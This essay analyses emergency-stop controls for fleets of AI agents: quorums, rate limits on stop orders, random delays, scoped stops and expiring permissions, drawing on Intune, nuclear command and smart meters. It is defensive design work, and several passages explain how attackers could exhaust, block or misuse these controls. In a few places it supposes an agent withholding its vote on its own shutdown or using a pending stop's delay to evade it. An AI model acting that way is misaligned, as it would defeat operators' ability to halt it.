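Dual control is a rule that two separate people or authorities must approve an action. If stopping the manufacturer's whole fleet of agents requires signatures from both the analyst and a colleague, an intruder at her console can't do it alone. The general form is a quorum, written *k*-of-*n*, in which an action needs approval from any *k* of the *n* people or authorities able to give it, called holders. Under a 2-of-3 rule, any two of three managers could stop the fleet.

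### What counts as dual control

Two-factor login requires an analyst to give two kinds of proof, such as a password and a physical security key. This makes her account harder to steal, but once logged in she can still act alone, even out of spite, and so can an intruder who takes over her session. CISA lists phishing-resistant login and a second administrator's approval as separate measures.

Consultation isn't dual control either. An analyst may be supposed to phone her manager before stopping the fleet, but if the system would obey her without the call, a thief using her credentials can skip it. In American nuclear command, for example, the president may consult advisers but can order a launch without their agreement. The two-person rule applies only to the people who carry out the order.

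A company can also require the second approval earlier, when an administrator requests her powers. *Hardening Intune* (Perez, 2026) recommends this for Microsoft's Global Administrator role. A colleague approves each activation, and the role lapses after an hour. Until then, the administrator can do anything the role allows without further approval. This lets her act immediately in an emergency, but an intruder who gets into her session during that hour has the same freedom.

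### How a quorum changes both risks

Let *c* be the chance that an attacker controls a given holder's approval when he wants to use it. Let *u* be the chance that a given holder is unavailable in a real emergency. Assume for now that the holders are independent of one another.

A false activation takes at least *k* compromised holders, so its probability is

*F* = Σ<sub>*i* = *k*…*n*</sub> C(*n*, *i*) *c*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *c*)<sup>*n* − *i*</sup>

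where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* holders out of *n*. A needed stop fails when fewer than *k* holders are available, which means that at least *n* − *k* + 1 are missing:

*D* = Σ<sub>*j* = *n* − *k* + 1…*n*</sub> C(*n*, *j*) *u*<sup>*j*</sup> (1 − *u*)<sup>*n* − *j*</sup>

For a 2-of-3 rule, the first formula reduces to 3*c*²(1 − *c*) + *c*³. If *c* is 1%, the result is about 0.030%. The table uses this value of *c* and a *u* of 5%, both invented.

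| Rule | False activation | Failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1% | 5% |
| 1-of-3 | 2.97% | 0.013% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.030% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.001% | 0.12% |

Replacing a single holder with a 2-of-2 rule makes a false activation 100 times less likely but nearly doubles the chance that a needed stop fails. A 2-of-3 rule makes both failures less likely than a single holder does, which is why designers of such systems favour it.

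But a single holder is rarely the right comparison. A company with three analysts, each able to stop the agents alone, already has a 1-of-3 rule. If it moves to 2-of-3, false activations become about 100 times less likely and failures on demand 58 times more likely. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

The formulas also overstate the reliability of dual control because they don't account for compromised holders refusing genuine stops. An attacker who wants a dangerous agent to keep running can have these holders withhold approval. If every compromised holder refuses, the failure rate for genuine stops rises from 9.75% to about 11.5% for 2-of-2, and from 0.73% to about 1.0% for 2-of-3.

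An honest holder may approve a request without reading it. Suppose an attacker has stolen one of the three accounts and asks both of the other holders, each of whom approves 30% of requests unread. He then has a 51% chance of getting the second approval he needs. This gives the 2-of-3 rule an overall false activation rate of about 1.5%, which is higher than the rate for a single careful analyst because there are three accounts to steal instead of one.

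### One identity system behind every approval

The most doubtful assumption is that the holders are independent. At most companies, they all log in through the same identity system, so an intruder who takes it over can approve as all of them.

If the chance of such a takeover is *s*, the probability of false activation becomes *s* + (1 − *s*)*F*. With *s* at 0.5%, the 2-of-3 rate rises from 0.030% to about 0.53%, almost all of it from the shared system. Adding more holders then barely helps. A 3-of-5 rule has a thirtieth of the independent risk of 2-of-3, but its total is still about 0.50%. Dual control still reduces the risk, but 2-of-3 makes false activation only about three times less likely than with a single holder, whose rate would be about 1.5%, instead of 34 times less likely.

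The company would gain more by giving some holders a separate way to approve, such as a hardware key that the stop service checks itself. No single system should be able to supply *k* approvals, so under a 2-of-3 rule at most one holder can depend on any one system. If two holders still use the shared identity system, an intruder who takes it over can supply both approvals.

Holders can also become unavailable together. If approval requires a shared identity system that is down 1% of the time, the 2-of-3 failure rate rises from 0.73% to about 1.7%. Sleep is probably a more common cause of joint absence. A holder who is unavailable 5% of the time on average may be asleep at three in the morning, when an attacker would choose to act. If each holder has a 40% chance of missing the call, a 2-of-3 stop fails 35% of the time and a 2-of-2 stop 64% of the time. A company that wants dual control for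 emergencies therefore needs at least *k* holders on duty at every hour, and the main expense is their wages rather than software.

A quorum can arise without anyone choosing it, because an effective stop may require action in several places. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which covers the legal side of interrupting AI agents, observes that distributed control requires coordination whenever no party can secure a halt alone. If the manufacturer, its software vendor and its model provider must all act, the stop has the same chance of failing as under a 3-of-3 rule, about 14% with the same *u*. It gives little of that rule's protection, because each party can probably still cause an outage by itself.

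### Microsoft's second administrator

The best-documented example of dual control over a mass command comes from device management. After intruders attacked Stryker by using Microsoft Intune to erase devices, three organisations gave much the same advice within a week. Microsoft (2026) published its recommendations on 14 March. Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share security information, published *Best Practices* (2026) on 17 March, calling for a second approver on all destructive Intune commands. CISA issued its alert the next day.

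CISA urged companies to require approval from a second administrative account for sensitive or high-impact actions, including wiping devices and changing applications, scripts, configurations or administrators' roles. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies CM0111* gives instructions for setting this up in Intune. CISA said the principles also apply to similar software.

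Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes Intune's version, called Multi Admin Approval. An administrator who orders a wipe must enter a justification, and Intune holds the request until a member of a designated group approves or rejects it. If the request is approved, the administrator who made it must select "Complete" before Intune carries out the wipe. Nobody can approve their own request, not even a Global Administrator.

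This suits planned changes much better than emergencies. Intune doesn't notify approvers of new requests, so anyone making an urgent request has to contact them directly. An attacker with a stolen account can call them too, and approvers who are used to urgent calls from colleagues may not be suspicious. The "Complete" step adds more delay if the requester is doing something else. Intune also rejects a new request for an object that already has one pending, so an attacker who files first might block a genuine request until an approver rejects his. Requests stay open for up to three days. An emergency stop for AI agents should execute as soon as the last approval arrives, and an unanswered request should expire within minutes.

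The rule compares accounts, so one person who controls two accounts can satisfy it. At Stryker the attackers reportedly created a Global Administrator account for themselves. Someone with that much power could probably create another account, add it to the approving group and use it to approve their own wipe. Perez says Multi Admin Approval would have directly prevented most attacks that wipe whole fleets. The law firm Alston & Bird says only that it addresses some of the activity at Stryker. This more cautious view seems right, though the extra steps would have slowed the intruders and given staff more chances to notice them. Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* likewise treats CISA's steps as essential but says they don't fully address the broader architecture.

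A company can put changes to administrators' roles under the same rule, which should make the trick harder. But Microsoft warns that this can cause a deadlock. If the approving group doesn't yet have the role it needs, somebody must assign it, and that assignment needs the group's approval. To break the deadlock, the company has to delete the rule, wait three to five minutes, fix the roles and create the rule again. If one administrator can do this alone, a thief using that administrator's account can also delete the rule.

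It is also unclear whether the approval rule applies to programs that manage devices without a person at the console. Microsoft says it covers actions through Intune's programming interfaces, but Perez describes programs with Intune permissions as an entirely separate path, which companies have to audit on its own. A company can test this by having one of its programs try to wipe a spare laptop.

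Microsoft advises companies to document an emergency bypass and review each use afterwards. A bypass that one person can use amounts to a 1-of-1 rule alongside the quorum, and an attacker will target whichever is easier. If the bypass credential has a 0.2% chance of being stolen, it adds nearly seven times as much risk as the whole 2-of-3 quorum had under independence. Perez recommends keeping such credentials in a sealed envelope in a safe, which makes them hard to steal but slow to use.

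### Missile crews and a false missile alert

American nuclear forces apply the two-person rule so that nobody is alone with the means to launch a weapon. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must turn their launch switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to turn both. A launch also normally needs a matching command from a second centre. Each squadron has five centres, any of which can command all the squadron's missiles, so the arrangement is roughly a 2-of-5 quorum of centres, with a 2-of-2 quorum inside each.

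With the earlier invented figures, each centre would be out of action 9.75% of the time, but a launch would fail for lack of crews only about 0.04% of the time. A false launch would require four compromised officers. The squadron keeps both failed and false launches rare by having ten trained officers on duty around the clock, and very few companies would pay for that to protect a stop button.

Dual control over nuclear weapons also has a different purpose. A false launch is so much worse than a delayed one that almost any amount of checking is justified. With AI agents, a false stop and a missed one may do similar amounts of harm, and it isn't always obvious which does more. So although the nuclear rule is good evidence that dual control can work under time pressure, it is poor evidence that stop orders need it.

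Hawaii's false missile alert is a closer parallel, since sending a false warning and failing to send a real one were both serious mistakes, and speed mattered. On 13 January 2018, an employee of the state's emergency management agency sent a warning to phones across Hawaii that a ballistic missile was approaching. His colleagues were running a drill, but he later said he had believed the attack was real. He clicked yes when the software prompted him to confirm the alert. That prompt was the only check, and it could not catch a sincere mistake because the person confirming the alert was the one who had made the mistake. Other officers on duty understood that it was a drill, so requiring a second officer's approval would probably have prevented the alert.

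The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because it had not prepared one. Afterwards it required two people to send such an alert and prepared a cancellation that staff could issue quickly. A missile from North Korea would have arrived in roughly 20 minutes, so a second approval that took ten would have used up half the warning time. A second approval takes seconds in a staffed control room, because the other officer is sitting a few feet away. The manufacturer could get the same speed by putting two analysts on each shift, but would lose most of that benefit if the second approver were a manager at home.

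### Who can trigger the AI kill switches

The security company CrowdStrike launched an "AI Kill Switch" on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. The switch is meant to end a running agent, keep it from restarting and cut off its access to the customer's network. CrowdStrike says that "an authorized administrator triggers the action" and that the audit trail records it. The announcement doesn't mention a second approver.

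That matters more because one command can affect so much. CrowdStrike's *Secure AI agents everywhere they operate* describes the switch as cutting off access to chosen AI models and providers at a central gateway, and lists the ability to stop agents by type as "coming soon". If all of a company's agents use one provider through that gateway, a single administrator could apparently stop them all. Customers may be able to add an approval step with other software, but the product's description doesn't list one as a requirement.

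Okta, which sells identity systems, also leaves it to people to trigger its kill switch for AI agents. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its authorisations, but nothing in the description requires more than one person to take these three steps. Axios likewise writes of "an operator" who can use MuleSoft's switch to halt an entire company account.

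Some products can trigger a shutdown without anyone's approval. Trust3 AI's switch can trip automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*.

Of the proposals for AI agents, the AEGIS draft comes closest to dual control. It suggests that someone senior confirm a stop, which is weaker than having the software require it. The NCSC's interim advice, as reported, includes no second approver. Vendors could add this check with little new design. Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* describes a similar feature in its office software, which can require a second administrator's approval before anyone turns two-step login on or off.

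The vendors may think that their customers fear a rogue agent more than a rogue administrator. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga says that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. A second approver could help with that by looking at different evidence, but would add little beyond delay if she saw only the alarm her colleague had already seen.

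### Different quorums for different orders

The usual compromise is to let one person order a small stop but require two for a mass stop. The analyst could suspend the payments agent at once, but she would need a colleague's approval to suspend all 1,000 agents. This puts the delay where a false activation would do the most harm. Device management already works in a similar way. In the roles that Perez recommends, help-desk staff can lock or restart a device themselves, but wiping one requires a senior role and a second approval.

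It is hard to tell a small shutdown from a large one because agents can create sub-agents and lend them their permissions. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes revocation that invalidates every credential derived, directly or indirectly, from the revoked one. Stopping one agent at the top could therefore stop hundreds, so the software should count everything an order would reach before deciding how many approvals it needs. An intruder could also stop the agents one at a time, so the software must keep a running total across orders and require a second approval to exceed a cap.

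Restricting each person's scope also provides part of the same protection. Microsoft recommends limiting administrators to the devices of one region or business unit. An analyst who can stop only the European agents can't cause a worldwide outage, and she doesn't have to wait for anyone else's approval.

Another asymmetric rule requires one person to stop an agent and two to restart it. It suits cases where the main worry is a dangerous agent, because a fraudster who has taken over the payments agent would need two approvals to restart it after a stop. It makes extortion harder to deal with, because an extortionist needs only one stolen account to cause an outage and the company needs two people to end it. A 2-of-3 rule for restarts would reduce that problem, as long as the holders can still log in. Perez advises companies to keep at least one recovery workstation outside Intune, so that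 a fleet-wide wipe doesn't destroy the machine they need for the repair. Restart approvers likewise need access that doesn't depend on the agents' stop system.

Another option is to let one person pause the whole fleet immediately for ten minutes, but require a second person to extend the pause. Someone must decide beforehand what happens if no second approver answers. Letting the agents resume would also restart any dangerous one, while keeping them paused would let one person stop the fleet alone, which the second approval is meant to prevent. For agents that handle payments, I expect most companies would let them resume with tighter spending limits, but a laboratory testing dangerous capabilities should keep them paused. The software must also prevent the same account from starting another pause as soon as the last one ends.

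These arrangements borrow from device management and machinery. The published descriptions of CrowdStrike's, Okta's and MuleSoft's switches contain nothing like them.

### When the second approver is too slow

Dual control delays shutdown in every genuine emergency, but it helps only when someone tries to abuse the switch. If the harm grows quickly, a delay of a few minutes can outweigh everything in the table.

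Suppose a false mass stop costs $1 million, a failed stop costs $2 million, and the company faces one attempt to abuse the switch for each real emergency. Moving from 1-of-3 to 2-of-3 then reduces expected losses from false stops by about $29,400 and increases expected losses from failed stops by about $14,250. The net saving is about $15,150, before counting any damage the agents do while waiting for the second approval. If that approval takes ten minutes, the change is worthwhile only when the agents do less than about $1,500 of damage a minute. Knight Capital was losing money at more than 6,000 times that rate. If the second approver sits at the next desk and needs 20 seconds, the break-even rate rises to about $45,000 a minute, still far below Knight's losses.

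Delay does more harm when damage spreads than when it accumulates at a steady rate. If the number of compromised agents doubles every minute, a ten-minute wait multiplies that number by about 1,000.

At the fastest speeds, the objection applies to any human approval. If an agent can do its damage in a few seconds, even one analyst is too slow, so removing the second doesn't solve the problem. The company needs an automatic stop, preferably a narrow one, after which people can decide on anything broader. But a series of narrow stops might never catch up with a danger that is both fast and widespread, like the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. A company that expects such a danger may have to let one person, or a monitor, pause everything, and accept that an attacker will sometimes be able to do so too.

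A monitoring model could also serve as one of the two approvers. It can respond within seconds at any hour, and an intruder with the analyst's password would still have to convince it that there was danger. The intruder might do so with planted text, as in other provoked shutdowns, but this is an extra step. The monitor must be separate from the agents it helps to stop, because an agent that voted on its own shutdown could withhold its approval. *The Law of Stop* argues that agents should have no say in whether a valid stop order applies to them and no way to switch off its enforcement.

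Companies can reduce their need for a fast stop by requiring the second approval for the agent's riskiest actions instead. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance. When an agent steps outside its job, 38% said they wait for a person to approve the action, 11% block it automatically and 24% only log it. If nobody is available to approve a large payment to a new bank account, the payment waits and the rest of the agent's work continues. The manufacturer could tolerate an hour's delay in approving that payment, but never in approving a stop order.

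## Limits on how many agents can be stopped, and how fast

Requiring a second approver offers no protection once an attacker controls two accounts or has persuaded a colleague to approve. A rate limit, which caps how many stop commands take effect in a given time, still works then because it doesn't depend on who issued the commands.

### Limits on actions and limits on stop orders

Rate limits already exist for AI agents, but they usually restrict the agents' own actions. For example, an agent that can make only ten payments a minute can't empty an account in seconds. These limits don't restrict a person who orders agents to stop.

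*Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, a tutorial for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, describes four levels of privilege for agents. A standard agent can make 20 requests a second, with bursts of up to 40, while an untrusted one can make 5 a second, with bursts of up to 10. Another limiter caps the combined requests of all agents.

The toolkit also has a kill switch. Its kill command takes an agent's name, a session and a reason, then ends the agent immediately and rolls back its unfinished steps. The tutorial doesn't mention a cap on the number of kills or a second approval, so a script could presumably kill 10,000 agents by running the command once for each.

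A limit on an agent's actions can help an attacker shut it down. The tutorial's sample code refuses an agent's excess requests, then kills the agent after more than ten refusals. Someone able to send requests in a standard agent's name could therefore kill it with a burst of about 51 requests: 40 to use up its allowance and 11 to be refused. The tutorial later adds a stricter outer limit on web traffic, which would block most of that burst before the inner limiter counted it.

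### A token bucket for stop orders

The toolkit uses a token bucket, which would work just as well for stop orders. The bucket starts full, with *b* tokens, and gains *r* more each minute until it is full again. Stopping one agent uses one token. When the bucket is empty, further stops have to wait.

Suppose a rate limit allows *b* agents to be stopped at once and *r* more each minute. If staff detect and block an attack after *T* minutes, the attacker has stopped at most *b* + *rT* agents. For a company with 10,000 agents, *b* = 100, *r* = 50 and staff who need ten minutes, that is 100 + 50 × 10 = 600 agents, or 6% of the fleet. If the agents are only paused and each takes one person a minute to restart, ten people can restart 600 in an hour. Restarting all 10,000 would take them nearly 17 hours.

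The same cap also slows genuine emergency shutdowns. Stopping *n* agents takes (*n* − *b*)/*r* minutes, so the company would need 58 minutes to stop 3,000. Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face would take 12 minutes to stop, provided no others joined. If a danger spread to more than 50 new agents a minute, it would reach agents faster than the cap allowed the company to stop them.

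| Burst *b* | Refill *r* per minute | Agents stopped by a ten-minute attack | Time to stop 3,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 120 | About 5 hours |
| 100 | 50 | 600 | 58 minutes |
| 500 | 50 | 1,000 | 50 minutes |
| 100 | 200 | 2,100 | 14.5 minutes |
| No cap | No cap | 10,000 | Immediate |

Adjusting the numbers can't remove this conflict. A full bucket allows at most twice as many stops in 20 minutes as in ten, so a company that wants to lose no more than 600 agents in a ten-minute attack can't stop more than 1,200 in 20 minutes.

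Faster detection helps more. If staff could recognise and block a false mass stop within two minutes, the company could raise *r* to 250 and still lose only 600 agents. A genuine stop of 3,000 agents would then take less than 12 minutes. An empty bucket is a useful alarm, since ordinary work should rarely use 100 stops at once. If nobody responds to the alarm, the cap only delays the attacker, who would stop all 10,000 agents in 3 hours and 18 minutes at the original settings.

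The analyst should also stop the agents that can do the most harm first. If 100 of the 3,000 agents can move money and the rest only draft e-mails, stopping those 100 first greatly reduces the harm the cap does over the 58 minutes.

### Stolen accounts and used-up allowances

These figures assume that the company shares one bucket. If each administrator has a separate bucket, an attacker with *m* stolen accounts can stop *m*(*b* + *rT*) agents. Five accounts would let him stop 3,000 agents in ten minutes, and 17 would let him stop the entire fleet. An intruder who can create administrator accounts, as the attackers at Stryker reportedly did, can give himself as many buckets as he needs.

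A global cap closes this gap by counting stops from all accounts together, so the attacker can again stop at most 600 agents, however many accounts he has stolen.

But an attacker can use up a shared allowance. Suppose a fraudster controls one payments agent and wants to keep it running. He sends the company orders to stop 3,000 harmless agents, so the analyst's order to stop the payments agent queues behind them and takes effect 58 minutes later. If the software rejects excess orders instead of queueing them, she has to compete with his script for the one new token issued every 1.2 seconds.

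Microsoft's tutorial shows the same effect with ordinary requests. Three agents use up a global burst limit of three requests, and the limiter refuses a fourth agent that still has plenty of its own allowance left. The fraudster might not need a stolen account to do this with stop orders. If the company's monitors can stop agents automatically, a planted document that sets off alarms for 100 agents would empty the bucket.

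One remedy is to combine the global cap with a lower cap on each account. If each account can stop 20 agents at once and 10 more each minute, an attacker who steals one account can stop 120 agents in ten minutes, which leaves four fifths of the global allowance for everyone else. An attacker with five stolen accounts could still use all of it.

The company can also reserve part of the allowance, perhaps 20 tokens and 10 of the 50 added each minute, for a hardware key at the security desk. An attacker using ordinary accounts could then stop at most 480 agents in ten minutes, and the analyst could still stop the payments agent immediately. The reserve would be much less useful in a large emergency. If the attacker were using up the rest of the allowance, the analyst would need about five hours to stop 3,000 agents.

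### Lifting the cap with a second approval

The best way to avoid delaying a large genuine stop is probably to let a second approval lift the cap. If an analyst orders 3,000 agents to stop, the first 100 stop immediately, and another 50 stop each minute while she finds a colleague to approve the order. If he approves it after two minutes, 200 agents have already stopped and the other 2,800 stop at once, so the whole stop takes two minutes instead of 58.

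This also removes much of the objection to dual control, because the shutdown begins before the second person answers. An attacker with one account can still stop only 600 agents. If he obtains both approvals, the cap no longer helps, and the quorum formulas describe the risk.

The approval should apply only to a named list of agents and expire soon. If it lifted the cap for all agents, an attacker could stop the rest of the fleet in the same few minutes. The attacker might even stage an emergency for that purpose. Anderson and Fuloria's limit on meter takeovers has the same weakness.

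### Caps on device wipes and meter commands

Companies that manage laptops and phones can already buy software with a cap of this kind. Omnissa's *Wipe Protection* (2026) describes one in Workspace ONE, a competitor of Microsoft Intune. An organisation sets how many devices can be wiped in a given period, for example ten in 20 minutes. If administrators or automatic processes exceed that limit, the software holds further wipes and e-mails the administrators, who can approve or reject each one.

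The hold is stricter than a token bucket, because nothing more goes through until somebody intervenes. An attacker who knew the setting could stay just below it, but even ten wipes every 20 minutes is only 720 a day. At that rate, wiping the almost 80,000 devices reportedly erased at Stryker would take 111 days. *How the "Stryker" Intune Wipe Incident Highlights a Critical Gap*, a post by the IT integrator WWT, points to this feature as a guardrail against mass wipes.

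The weakness of Omnissa's hold on wipes is that the person who orders them may also be able to lift it. Several kinds of administrator can open the wipe log by default, and Omnissa's description doesn't require a second person to approve a wipe. Someone who stole a sufficiently powerful account could apparently order the wipes, wait for the hold and then approve them. An administrator can also unlock the whole system, which resets the counter and lets more wipes through. A system for stopping agents would be safer if administrators had to approve individual orders instead of using a general unlock.

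In Britain's smart-meter network, energy companies send commands to meters through the Data Communications Company (DCC), which counts them. Under Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures*, each energy company sets a warning threshold and a quarantine threshold for critical commands. When a company exceeds its quarantine threshold, the DCC holds the commands instead of sending them to the meters. Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection* describes a further threshold for the total from all companies. This combination of individual and global caps defeats an attacker with several accounts.

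To raise its threshold, even during an attack, an energy company has to submit a signed file with a higher sequence number than the previous one, so that an old file can't be replayed. The DCC telephones a senior officer at the company if the new threshold looks inconsistent with the DCC's guidance. A normal change can take up to 72 hours and an urgent one up to 24.

The safeguard still depends on companies setting sensible thresholds. Smart DCC's *Anomaly Detection Threshold (ADT) June 2023 Release user guidelines* (2023) includes sample entries with a threshold of 999,999 commands, one of them for a 24-hour period. A company that copied this number would have almost no protection. According to the guidelines, before June 2023 a company that set no threshold for a critical command could send that command any number of times. A missing threshold now counts as zero, so the DCC quarantines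 every such command.

A default limit of zero makes sense for commands that can usually wait, but it would be dangerous for stop orders because a newly created security account could not stop even one agent. An unlimited default would also be dangerous, so an account with no limit set should probably get a small allowance.

The British procedure for releasing genuine commands would also be far too slow for an emergency. The energy company must submit another signed file, marking each command for release or deletion, and the DCC then has up to 24 hours to act. The rules allow no exceptions. A cap on AI shutdowns could copy the thresholds and signed changes, but it would need to release genuine commands within seconds.

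### Random delays at the meter

All these caps rely on a central system that counts the commands, and an intruder who takes over that system may be able to change the count. *Delay Makes a Difference* (2013), a conference paper on smart meters, instead proposes that each meter wait a random time before carrying out an order to connect or disconnect a home.

The paper models an attacker who has already succeeded in issuing malicious commands. University of Illinois' *Case Studies*, which summarises the project, calls the delay a last line of defence for when authentication and key management have failed. The delay makes electricity demand change gradually, which matters because an attacker who switched many homes on and off together could disturb the grid's frequency. It also gives the utility time to notice the attack and stop it.

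The researchers found that delays of two hours or less, drawn from a geometric distribution, could greatly reduce the size of an attack with little effect on a utility's daily work. Under this distribution, a meter has the same chance *p* of carrying out a waiting order in each minute, so the share of meters that have acted after *T* minutes is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

As an invented example, suppose an attacker orders a million meters to disconnect and *p* is 1/60, so the average wait is an hour. About 17,000 homes lose power in the first minute and about 155,000 in the first ten. If the utility then cancels the pending orders, the other 845,000 homes keep power. Without a way to cancel them, almost all the homes would eventually lose power.

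The claim that ordinary customers would hardly notice a random delay is plausible, except for customers who are moving. Before the Tennessee utility MTEMC had remote switches, its staff disconnected meters one by one, and a customer who had paid an overdue bill could wait one or two hours for them, according to T&D World. A random delay of up to two hours would be no worse. But MTEMC now carries out all move-in reconnections at 8 a.m. and all move-out disconnections at 10 a.m. With a random delay, customers would no longer know exactly when to expect them.

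The researchers also found that a utility's ordinary outages affect how well it withstands an attack. One likely reason is that an attack that cuts power to a few thousand homes is harder to notice where storms often cause outages. Similarly, a company whose agents regularly crash may take longer to notice that someone is stopping them.

The paper reports modelling, not a trial with real customers, and applying its idea to AI agents is an extrapolation. An attacker can't use up a random delay, which is a clear advantage over a token bucket, but the delay applies even to a single stop. The analyst who wants to suspend one payments agent would wait an hour on average, which would be unacceptable if the agent were dangerous. A token bucket with any tokens left would let her suspend it immediately.

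A company could instead delay only the stops that exceed its normal allowance, each by a random time of up to a few minutes. The delay should also operate outside the agent, for example in the identity system, because an AI agent that could see a waiting stop order might use the time to evade it, which a meter can't do.

### Stopping one agent at a time

Limiting what each stop halts reduces the damage from a false stop without delaying a genuine one. MuleSoft says its Agent Kill Switch can halt anything from one request to a whole company account, so operators can contain one agent while a dozen others keep running. It also says that a single "Restore" returns the agent to its exact earlier state, so that a false alarm causes a delay of a few seconds.

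These are the vendor's claims, and the promise about restoration is probably too optimistic. The gateway may restore access in seconds, but it can't undo a missed payment deadline or establish whether the bank received an agent's last instruction. Under the procedure in the product's documentation, MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, an operator finds each quarantined agent, reviews it, selects the restore command and confirms. At an assumed 30 seconds per agent, one person would need five hours to restore 600.

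Agents reach their models through gateways called model proxies. MuleSoft advertises a block across all of them, but according to its documentation, a quarantine covers only proxies to which the customer has applied the kill-switch policy. Staff have to apply the policy to each proxy separately, and a quarantined agent could presumably keep using any proxy they miss.

JetStream, a security company, makes a similar claim for a product that stops one agent by revoking its own access rights. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* reports the company's announcement that the shutdown affects only that agent and that staff can reverse it. JetStream's chief executive says that if one system goes wrong, customers "stop that one and everything else keeps running". The announcement gives no test results.

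Even if each command stops only one agent, the total number of stops needs a cap, because a script sending ten commands a second would stop 10,000 agents in under 17 minutes. Neither MuleSoft's documentation nor JetStream's announcement mentions such a cap. In MuleSoft's documentation, one user reviews an agent and confirms its quarantine, which slows down anyone using the ordinary screen. But the policy also has a field listing agents to block, with no stated maximum, so someone with permission to edit the policy might block many agents at once.

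If the analyst is limited to 100 single-agent stops but can also stop the whole company account, a thief with her login will choose the account-wide command. The software should count that command as 10,000 stops, which would exceed the cap and require the second approval. VMware, in an older description of Workspace ONE, advises customers to set a lower maximum for riskier bulk actions. A wipe, for example, should be allowed to reach far fewer devices than a harmless request to report in.

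A stop order with a narrow scope can also leave too many agents running. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that stopping an agent may require intervention on each of its sub-agents. If the payments agent has passed work to 20 sub-agents, stopping only the parent may leave all 20 still paying suppliers. Including the sub-agents in the order makes the stop effective, but the company needs an accurate record of which agent created which, and the order should use 21 tokens, one for each agent.

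### Slowing an agent before stopping it

Throttling, which reduces how often an agent can act, lets staff respond to a doubtful alarm without stopping the agent. Suppose the payments agent makes 40 payments an hour and the company reduces this to four while the analyst investigates for half an hour. If a fraudster has taken over the agent, he gets two payments through instead of 20. If the alarm is false, 18 payments are late, whereas a full pause would have delayed all 20.

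Microsoft's toolkit can also warn an agent's software to slow down once it has used 80% of its allowance, before any requests fail. This helps when an agent is stuck in a loop by accident, but does little against a hijacked agent, whose controller can ignore the warning.

Throttling is a poor defence when one action can do great harm. An agent limited to four payments an hour could still send $10 million in one of them, so the company should limit the value of payments as well as their number. Throttling also leaves a dangerous agent active, which a laboratory testing cyber-attacks would be unlikely to accept.

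A read-only mode works better in such cases. The payments agent could continue to read invoices and prepare payments, but a clerk would have to send them. *Revocation and Kill Switch*, documentation from the vendor Civic, describes four levels of revocation, the first of which blocks a single tool. In its example, an agent can no longer delete calendar events but can still read and create them. After a false alarm, most of the agent's work is already done, and staff only have to catch up on the blocked actions.

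An agent with read-only access can still be dangerous. If it has seen customers' bank details, it may be able to leak them through a web search or a message to another agent. When a leak is suspected, the useful restriction is on the agent's outgoing connections.

H.R. 9917, a bill in the US House of Representatives, also provides for graduated measures. A company that adopts them has to protect each step as carefully as the full stop, because an attacker can misuse the milder ones too. Throttling 1,000 agents to a tenth of normal speed removes as much work as stopping 900, but a cap that counted only complete stops would not limit throttling.

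The token bucket can deduct more tokens for more severe interventions. Microsoft's version already lets developers set how many tokens each request uses, although the tutorial applies this to agents' actions. For shutdowns, pausing an agent might use one token, throttling it by 90% might use 0.9, and erasing it might use ten. With a burst limit of 100 tokens, an attacker could then immediately pause 100 agents but erase only ten.

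## Permission that expires unless renewed

Signatures, second approvals and caps all apply to stop orders that reach their target. If a fraudster jams the channel between the analyst's console and the payments agent, the agent keeps running because no stop order arrives. With an expiring permission, the agent can run only while it holds a recent authorisation, so it stops if no renewal arrives. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the pedal or handle that some train drivers have to keep pressed.

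### From issue to lapse

Suppose that at 09:00 the manufacturer's identity system issues the payments agent a signed permission that expires at 10:00. A gateway between the agent and the bank, outside the agent's control, checks the permission before passing on each payment.

At 09:30 the agent's harness requests a new permission. The identity system checks that the agent isn't on the company's stop list, then issues a permission that lasts until 10:30. If the request fails, the harness keeps trying, and the old permission stays valid until 10:00.

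If no replacement has arrived by 10:00, the company might allow a ten-minute grace period in which the agent can finish payments it has begun but can't start new ones. A grace period with full powers would just extend the permission. After the ten minutes, the permission lapses completely, the gateway rejects all the agent's requests, and the remaining invoices go to the clerks.

A regular signal, or heartbeat, does the same over seconds. A monitor might send the gateway a signal every ten seconds while the agent is allowed to run. If 1% of the signals go missing at random, a gateway that stops the agent after one miss would stop it falsely about every 17 minutes. Waiting for three misses in a row reduces this to about once every 117 days, but a genuine stop then takes up to 30 seconds. A fleet of 1,000 agents would still have eight or nine false stops a day.

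OpenAI's Control Room closely resembles this design, because its inference engines serve a job only while they hold a current permission for it.

### Blocking the renewal

Cutting off the payments agent now makes it stop. To keep it running, the fraudster needs a new permission at least once an hour, so he has to steal the issuing key or tamper with the gateway, both of which are usually harder than jamming a connection.

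Expiring permissions make the extortionist's job easier, because he no longer needs a valid stop order, only a way to prevent renewals from arriving. He could flood the identity system with traffic, cut its network link, or set the gateway's clock forward so that every permission looks expired. Signature checks and caps on stop orders don't help, because he sends no stop order. An accident can have the same effect. If the identity system's own certificate expires over a weekend, the whole fleet may be down on Monday.

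Expiry also protects only the last part of the stop path. If the identity system automatically renews every agent that isn't on the stop list, a fraudster can keep an agent running by blocking the analyst's attempt to add it to the list. The company could make renewal depend on a regular signal from the security desk, but that gives the extortionist another way to stop the agents, by blocking the signal.

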